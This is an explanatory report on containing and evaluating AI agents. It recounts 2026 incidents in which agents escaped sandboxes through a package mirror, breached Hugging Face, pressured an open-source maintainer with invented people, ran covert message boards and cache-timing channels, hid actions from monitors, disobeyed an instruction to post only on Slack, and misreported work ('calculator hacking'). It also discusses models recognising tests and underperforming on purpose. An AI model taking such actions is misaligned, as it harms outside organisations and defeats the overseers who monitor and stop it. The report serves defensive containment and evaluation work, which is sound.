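Some of these practices are already common. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five public attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* says its margins for version 4.0 reflect variation between runs. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists the tasks that ended in an error and keeps them all in the score. The same five tasks timed out under two harnesses, which suggests a problem with the tasks or the test system.

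Version numbers can also show which scores are comparable. Since version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a change in the first number means that models have to attempt the tasks again, for instance because the resource limits are different. A change in the second number means that only the grading has to be repeated, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

A reader can use this information to judge a 2-point lead. If the set-ups differ or are unknown, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points. If the set-ups match and the developer has published every attempt, the reader can calculate the error of the difference from the tasks where the models' results differ. If only the two scores are available, Wang's rule gives an error of about 1.8 points for models that score around 80% on the same 500 tasks in one run. The lead would then have to be about 3.5 points for chance to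 be an unlikely explanation.

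## Keeping test activity inside the test environment

When an agent's activity leaves the test environment, it can damage other people's systems. Running the test again can make a noisy score more reliable, but it can't undo that damage. In 2026, several developers and outside testers had agent activity leave their test environments, mostly during cybersecurity tests.

### Why shared services are part of the boundary

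Many tasks need software or web pages from outside the sandbox. In a common design, the sandbox has no direct internet connection but can reach a package mirror and sometimes a web cache, which fetches web pages for it. DeepSeek and OpenAI both used mirrors this way. In the research environment that OpenAI ran until July 2026, sandboxes for some tasks had no outside access, while others could install packages or browse through the cache.

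When a sandbox requests a package, the mirror sends its stored copy. If it has no copy, it usually downloads one from a public repository, so the mirror has the internet connection that the sandbox lacks. An agent that can get the mirror to request something other than a package can reach the internet without connecting to it directly. A firewall may not block this, because its rules allow sandboxes to contact the mirror and the mirror to contact the internet.

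A mirror also connects sandboxes to one another. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential for installing packages, and the agents could also use it to save files. This let them set up their message board on the mirror without exploiting a security flaw.

Anything agents save on a mirror can outlast their sandboxes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Files can also travel from the mirror into other sandboxes. One agent replaced a trusted disk image in the mirror's cache with its own version so that its practice target would load it. Any other sandbox that requested the image could have started with the agent's code inside, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

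A shared credential makes all of this worse because it must have every permission that any of the sandboxes needs, the mirror's log can't show which rollout used it, and cancelling it interrupts every task. In June, agents used OpenAI's shared credential and a flaw in the mirror to gain administrator access. It is safer to give each rollout its own read-only credential that covers only the packages on the task's list and expires when the rollout ends.

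A web cache needs similar limits. On 26 May, agents found access tokens exposed online for Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. They then used OpenAI's cache to create a repository there. The cache was therefore passing on requests that changed an outside system, which a cache that serves only stored pages can't do.

Even a connection that carries only requests to a language model can reveal information. When AISI limited the OpenClaw agent to such connections, the agent still worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research.

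A developer can find the real boundary by listing every service the sandbox can contact, then every system those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. An agent that takes over a login service, for instance, may be able to reach everything that service can.

### How agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's mirror ran on Artifactory, a package-management product from the company JFrog. Agents first saved a file there in April 2026, and by 26 May they had used the mirror to reach the internet. Staff saw several signs of trouble before OpenAI connected its agents to the breach:

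| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
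| 5 July | The mirror had failed under heavy agent use, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new tasks and blocked the flaws it had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by the mirror's accounts | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

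By 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route through the network. Stopping the run would not have repaired the mirror, but agents had gained administrator access on 26 June and kept using it until the mirror failed on 4 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The repairs in early July dealt with particular flaws but kept the same design, in which sandboxes depended on a mirror connected to the internet. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents got through the rebuilt mirror in a different way. They also set up a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

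On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network rules blocked its attempt to reach the internet directly, as designed, but the agent got around them by going through the mirror.

Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and broke in using credentials they found exposed online and flaws in the site's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

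On 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended, separate activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that started the company's response. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also found the address of OpenAI's mirror.

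That day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required microVMs for all its research sandboxes and cut off their outgoing traffic. It later removed the mirror from the research environment. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was off, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint still running.

Later experiments suggest that the test's setup contributed to the model's tendency to attack outside systems. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions that customers get in its coding product Codex, that tendency fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they are of limited use to testers because a test of maximum capability deliberately leaves out many of the product's safeguards.

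### Incidents in which the agent already had internet access

An agent can cause harm outside a sandbox without breaking out of it. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but according to OpenAI (2026), a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target in one task happened to have the same name as a real domain, so the model attacked a real website through a basic security flaw and used credentials it found. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

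Testers can reduce this risk by giving practice targets names that can't exist on the public internet, such as those ending in .test. They can also check from inside the sandbox that outside addresses do not respond. A failure to isolate the sandbox is more dangerous if the model has been told it is offline, because the model then has reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

Other developers have had similar problems. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its models attacked outside websites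 and systems or took unsanctioned actions on them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

The UK institute's testers had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked practice networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

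Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are weak evidence about which model is safer, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public.

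AISI's instructions listed the networks that agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic correctly pointed out that there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment. The agents did not need to escape, because they already had internet access. Testers therefore also have to limit what an agent can do over the connections they allow.

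The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI believes monitoring built for the evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

Some incidents may still be unknown. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. A notification does not necessarily mean an agent breached the organisation's systems.

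### Isolating the machine and the network separately

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. The inner layer covers the sandbox, and the outer layer covers the cluster of machines. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the outer layer as cutting the entire cluster off from the internet. An agent that takes over its sandbox and changes the network settings there should still face this outer layer, which it cannot change.

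Two layers help only if they do not share a weakness. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of getting past each layer, it gets past both 0.25% of the time. But if both layers trust the same package mirror and the agent takes it over, the second layer adds almost nothing. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from opening new connections.

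For tasks that need the web, OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world", an indexed collection of stored web material. According to Engadget, agents can use browsers and code environments, but these don't connect to live websites, and agents can communicate only with authorised agents. In August, OpenAI planned to let some research workloads fetch live pages, case by case. By October, it had decided to train frontier models with no internet access. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation, though working offline makes tests less realistic.

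AISI wants to keep its practice networks realistic, so it is building detailed controls over what agents can do on the internet. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remains.

### Watching a run and stopping it

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, according to Campus Technology. It did not monitor every training or inference job that used tools. The company has since extended monitoring to all frontier RL runs and evaluations and to internal use of Codex.

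Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system's stages. First, small classifiers called probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Campus Technology reports that this check covers every token the model generates. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

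Working in stages saves money because the more expensive reviewers see only a small share of the activity. If probes flagged 1% of 100,000 rollouts and the reviewer models forwarded 2% of those, the investigating agents would have to read 20 transcripts. OpenAI says the wider work of securing its research environments still took substantial engineering, cost a great deal and delayed frontier research.

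OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect concerning activity, and the most severe alerts go to people on call day and night. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone follows the procedure. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need good evidence that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

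Staff also need to be able to stop several runs at once. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every workload of a certain type, every run of an evaluation or every agent of a particular kind. Such tools depend on accurate records, so the platform should label each sandbox at creation with its model, checkpoint, evaluation and owner. Stopping a sandbox does not end programs the agent has started elsewhere or cancel credentials it has copied. During the July breach, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that kept checking for new instructions.

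OpenAI tested the monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the system after studying that incident.

A new lapse on 20 September provided a better test. A model in a training run that should have been offline found an error in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, and used the error to reach an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This was much faster than in July. But the network layers still failed, and 18 minutes is long enough for a model to send out information that nobody can get back.

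### What OpenAI's containment tests found

OpenAI has paused training twice since the breach. In August, it announced a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The second pause, after the September lapse, covered OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days.

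Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the results into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

It is hard to cut off a working cluster from the internet. OpenAI had removed many connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, the agents found flaws that gave them limited forms of internet access in almost every one of these services. Services that only the platform's operators think about can be as important to secure as the package mirror.

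Agents also found a way to communicate without a network. They changed what was in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and measured how long data took to load. Firewalls can't block this, because it relies on shared hardware rather than a network connection. OpenAI's monitoring now checks for models that try to collaborate. For the highest-risk tests, a developer could also run separate rollouts on different processors.

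One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone recognised the error as a security problem, but the project had not released a new version. A company that had installed every official update would still have been vulnerable.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes considerable effort, or one that the monitors would notice, so the decision to resume depended heavily on the monitors.

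### What outside reviewers found

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the two groups estimated that the system could monitor only about 75–94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

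The reviewers also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitors, and two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. In principle, Codex agents could also have bypassed their restrictions and acted with all the permissions of the person running them.

These findings do not show that the October controls are inadequate. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. The bypass also concerned coding agents used internally, not agents in a training sandbox. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

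But METR and Redwood have not verified those patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary and let the company redact sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their review therefore cannot show that the monitoring worked well enough to justify resuming training in October.

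OpenAI's record is also a reason for caution. It repaired the mirror and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. A model escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its environments in August. The evidence from September supports the claim that OpenAI would now notice an escape early, but it does not show that escapes have become unlikely.

OpenAI does not claim that its containment is complete. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, though Engadget notes that it has not explained what those improvements would be. It also still has its strongest models attack the environment. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to help test its defences. Outsiders who choose their own methods of attack could provide more independent evidence,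 especially if they can publish their findings.

### A checklist before a high-risk evaluation

In August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. A developer can settle the same points for its own tests by completing these steps before the first rollout:

1. Write down which systems the agent may use or attack, and how it may use any outside connection. Put the same rules in its instructions.
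2. Confirm that the task has a solution within those rules, by running the reference solution in the finished environment.
3. List every service that the sandbox can reach, directly or through another service, including logging and authentication. Remove those that the task does not need.
4. Replace live package mirrors and web access with fixed, read-only copies. If the test needs the live internet, record the reason and limit which sites and actions the agent can use.
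5. Give each rollout its own credentials, with the fewest permissions that work, and make them expire when the rollout ends.
6. Give practice targets names and addresses that cannot belong to real systems.
7. From inside the sandbox, try to reach the internet, the host and another sandbox. Repeat this after every change to the configuration.
8. With no agent running, switch off one network layer and check that the other still blocks traffic. Then do the reverse.
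9. Perform a harmless action that should trigger an alert, and measure how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the run.
10. Check that the agent cannot change the monitor's settings, delete its own logs or start another agent that the monitor does not cover.
11. Name the people who can stop the evaluation without asking for approval, and set a time after which it stops unless they have shown that an alert is false.
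12. Practise stopping every run of the evaluation and every job that uses the model, then search for any that are still active.
13. Prepare to cancel credentials and contact outside organisations quickly, and keep enough records to tell them what the agent did.

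## Making the test resemble real use

How reliably a well-contained test predicts a model's behavior with customers or staff depends on how far the test environment differs from real use. The harness and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) are often simpler in a test. Safeguards may be off, and some tools may be missing. Real sessions can last for days and involve files that people have built up over years, while a sandbox holds only what the task's author put there.

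### How a model's surroundings change its conduct

After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI found that using a production harness and system prompt on ExploitGym could reduce a model's attacks on out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100, compared with the lightweight, general prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI doesn't give the attack rates or the number of runs. It calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and Codex's in another.

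The comparison shows that a bare research setup can greatly overstate how often customers would see a behaviour. OpenAI replaced the harness and the prompt together, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and much of the drop may come from the model following that instruction.

The low rate is not evidence of how the same model would behave without those protections. OpenAI acknowledges that training and evaluation often lack them, and the breach happened in such a setting. A developer that cited the production result to justify weaker containment in its research cluster would be relying on safeguards the cluster does not have.

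The right setup depends on the claim being tested. For tests of capability, OpenAI recommends the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. In one AISI cybersecurity test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Tests of safeguards need the safeguards turned on and a realistic attack. OpenAI's guide does not specify what kind of harness to use in tests of misaligned conduct.

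Short tests can also miss misconduct. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a machine-learning contest only on Slack, the workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step, and a test with a 30-minute limit would have ended before the breach.

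### What a sandbox reveals to the agent

An agent can work out from its surroundings that it is in a test. The OpenClaw agent that identified AISI had been told to find out how and why staff had deployed it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes the other clues it found:

- A username in the container's DNS settings led it to an employee's full name.
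- Hardware identifiers and version strings revealed the cloud provider.
- Its own configuration files showed how AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models.
- A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which it reconstructed a chronology of AISI's research.

Timestamps can also reveal that a task is a test. If every file in a supposedly ten-year-old project dates from two minutes before the task began, an agent has good reason to be suspicious.

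AISI tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information. When staff added a proxy to hide internal addresses, the agent bypassed it and read AISI's domain name from the certificates of other services. Removing every detail may not help either, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test.

These leaks can make a behaviour test unreliable, because an agent that knows who is testing it may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform to look less capable. It could also pass the tester's details to outside services. However, AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can find out, but not how often one would look while doing another job.

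Hiding names does not remove the other differences between tests and real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) lists prompt structure, tool access, formatting and whether anything persists between sessions. According to the paper, adding more difficult or hostile test cases does not solve the problem. An agent that can tell tests from real use could pass all of them and misbehave only afterwards.

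### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, which gives something close to an upper limit because a model that can answer correctly may never consider the question while working. They also search a model's reasoning and replies for unprompted remarks about being tested, which gives a lower limit because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

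*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method on 12 models and collected earlier results, including those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a group of nine models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) searched for unprompted remarks in scenarios where a model could sabotage AI safety research. The GPT-5.2 figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.5.

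Some of the results use AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model and year of the result | How researchers measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Read its reasoning in tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs mentioned a test |
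| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Tracked unprompted remarks during training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| Nine frontier models, 2025 | Asked them to classify 1,000 transcripts | AUROC up to 0.83, and 0.95 for agent tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, 2026 | Searched reasoning and replies in sabotage scenarios | 36.3% and 17.1% of cases |
| GPT-5.2, 2026 | Asked separate copies to classify whole transcripts | Labelled 98.9–100% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests |
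| GPT-5.2, 2026 | Searched its reasoning | 1.2–26.8% of runs in alignment tests, 0.018% of real conversations |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Read its reasoning in tests for deliberate underperformance | 52% of samples, 0% in comparison samples |
| 12 models, 2026 | Asked them to classify 746 transcripts | AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89 |

The rows are not directly comparable because their tasks and questions differ. Results within one method can also depend on which transcripts and questions are used. Li and colleagues found that every model that judged transcripts rated those written by Claude as more like real use, so a different mix of real conversations could change the ranking. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. But in all three developers' families, the newest model recognised tests best.

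The clues that a model is being tested are often simple. Those cited in GPT-5.2's reasoning included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's result. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly in Apollo's test, although it recognised that a high score might block its release. But *EvalDetectBench* cites several groups that altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too. Redwood Research adds that an assessment's reliability may depend on the model's alignment. A misaligned model would have more reason to behave well when it noticed a test, so assessments would be least reliable for misaligned models, where they matter most.

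### Replaying real sessions

One way to make a test more realistic is to base it on real use. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason.

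Replays test safeguards against known failures in situations that no test author had to imagine, but they reveal little about failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also notes that the model may act differently in a replay, either by chance or because the environment was rebuilt imperfectly. If the model doesn't repeat the bad action, the safeguard has nothing to catch, so the developer should count only replays in which the model tries it again.

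Williams and colleagues used ordinary conversations instead of known failures. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

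The method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. It was right 92% of the time for disallowed content, such as sexual material, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. Awareness of being tested was also close to normal, with all three of the study's measures within 2.6 times their rates in real conversations.

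The evidence that these tests can forecast exact rates is weaker. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

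The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can miss problems that build up over a long session. It can miss rare disasters too, since a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, at least for chat. The study did not test a public substitute for agent sessions.

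### Simulating tools and websites

Replaying an agent's session is harder, because the new model may issue commands that the old one never did. Running those commands on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Developers can instead have another model make up the results. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, an auditor model plays the user and makes up the output of each tool. This lets testers stage rare situations, such as a chance to sabotage research, at little risk.

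Invented details often look fake. Researchers measure this by showing a model a simulated transcript and a real one and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the simulated transcript, so 50% means the model cannot tell the two apart.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make simulations more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger then gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. More natural user messages alone help less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that the structure of the story and the harmful scenario itself still revealed that it was a test.

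In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues ran the model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, while the auditor controlled what the model saw. The win rate on coding tasks rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for the stronger Opus 4.8. Having a copy of the tested model criticise the auditor's drafts also helped, though the revised scenarios sometimes drifted from what the test was meant to measure.

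OpenAI's tool simulator came much closer to real sessions. Williams and colleagues gave it four resources:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the codebase from the right moment, in a container where harmless commands could really run
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

Together these raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5% on internal Codex sessions. This test was easier than Ahlqvist and colleagues' in one respect, because both transcripts shared the same real beginning and differed only in the last turn. Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated whole coding sessions from a real first message, and neither of their techniques alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

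Making a test more realistic can raise or lower the rate of misbehavior it measures, or have no significant effect. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often models cheated. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in realistic scenarios, which lacked the extreme pressure that had led it to take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in the artificial ones. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, because it went along with harmful requests when they were hidden in routine work but had refused them when they were blunt. A developer therefore cannot assume that an artificial test will overstate misbehavior rather than understate it.

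For web tasks, a developer can record real pages and serve the copies. The agent then gets the same pages in every rollout, and nothing it does reaches the real site. This works well for tasks that only involve reading. But a recorded page cannot process an order or send a confirmation email, and if a link leads to a page that nobody saved, the agent may take it as a fault in the site or a clue that it is being tested.

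Simulated services can fill part of that gap. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates tasks that run without internet access and logs every service call on the server, so the grader doesn't depend on the agent's account. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) simulated high-risk operations and intercepted requests to outside servers, so the testers could record what the agent tried without letting it happen. Simulated services should sometimes fail, as real ones do. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a service that always works could hide that behaviour.

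### Limited live use

Live use requires no simulation, and it revealed failures of OpenAI's long-running model that earlier tests had missed. But a model's actions in live use have real consequences. Other contestants had already copied the model's method by the time OpenAI withdrew the GitHub submission.

Live tests also take work to set up and are hard to repeat. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to get an iOS app through Apple's submission process. Preparing the machine, the logging and the real email, GitHub and Apple accounts took about eight person-hours and $50 in model costs, and the researchers did two dry runs before the real attempt. A single attempt can show that an agent can do a task, but it cannot give a reliable success rate.

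Ordinary product statistics do not replace a test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, not whether it helps users check its work. To learn how a system behaves in live use, a developer has to grade its behavior in the live transcripts.

### What going offline costs

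When OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet in 2026, it reduced the chance of another escape but made some abilities harder to measure. Fixing a bug in an unchanging copy of a software library requires little outside access, but finding current information, coping with a website that has changed and using an unfamiliar online service are much harder to reproduce. AISI says many of its evaluations need outside services that it does not control, for example to see how agents respond to hostile content on the web.

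Running a test offline can also change how an agent behaves. OpenAI found that agents in training were especially likely to probe their environment when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. An offline test could therefore produce misconduct that would not occur with a working connection. The lack of a connection could also make it easier for the agent to recognise the test and behave unusually well as a result.

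Testers can avoid some of this loss. For example, they can plant malicious instructions in a recorded web page and see whether the agent follows them, without a live connection. Offline tests are also better for comparing models, because recorded pages do not change between runs. Live access is easiest to justify when testing whether an agent can handle unfamiliar services, and hardest to justify when testing dangerous capabilities, because a mistake could harm outsiders.

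### Estimating the gap

A developer can measure how much its test differs from real use. Williams and colleagues did so by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. The model and conversations matched those in production, so any consistent difference in rates had to come from the test environment. They then had GPT-5.4 write replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of outdated data. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for calculator hacking.

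Souly and colleagues also separated the effect of the task from that of the environment. They ran tasks from real Claude Code sessions through AISI's test harness and asked models to tell the results from the originals. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests in the same harness, so the clues came from the tasks themselves, and a better simulator would not remove them.

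The same approach works for other tests:

1. Choose one behaviour, such as deleting files without permission, and fix the grader before looking at any results.
2. Take a sample of tasks from real use, and run the same model on them in the test setup and in the production setup. If a live run would be too risky, use records of past sessions for the production side.
3. Starting from the test setup, change one feature at a time: the system prompt, then the harness, the tools, the safeguards, the time limit and the surrounding data. Return each feature to its test setting before changing the next.
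4. Starting from the production setup, remove one feature at a time. If two safeguards cover for each other, removing either one may change nothing, and the developer should also remove them together.
5. Compare the rates and their margins of error, and measure evaluation awareness in each setup.
6. After release, run the same grader on real sessions and compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 8% of 1,000 test runs, and adding the production system prompt lowers the rate to 3% in another 1,000 runs. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so the prompt clearly reduces deletions in the test. If the rate is still 3% when the developer removes that prompt from the full production setup, another safeguard in that setup is preventing the deletions.

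Measuring rare behaviour requires far larger samples. If 1,000 runs contain no deletions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At the real rate of calculator hacking, a developer would need about 28,000 conversations to expect ten cases. Developers also need to repeat the comparison for each new model, because newer models tend to be better at recognising tests and may respond differently to the same setup.

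## Using results to continue a training run or release a model

Developers use test results to decide whether to continue a training run, let staff use the model or release it, and which features to restrict. Each decision needs its own tests because the model's users, access and safeguards change between stages.

### Four decisions and who makes them

OpenAI divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet fully trust the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, alignment and the controls in the product become more important.

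The last column of the table gives OpenAI's own rules. The two columns before it describe a test that would suit each decision.

| Decision | Version to test | Safeguards during the test | Who decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, change or stop a training run | The latest checkpoint, with earlier ones for comparison | The run's own sandbox, network controls and monitors | Several senior leaders, each with a veto, under guidelines proposed in September 2026 |
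| Allow internal use | The checkpoint that staff will get | The monitors and permissions that staff will work under | A safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may examine |
| Release the model | The final version | Off for tests of capability, on for tests of the safeguards | Company leaders, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Restrict features | The final version, with and without the feature | The settings that each group of users will get | The same people who decide on release |

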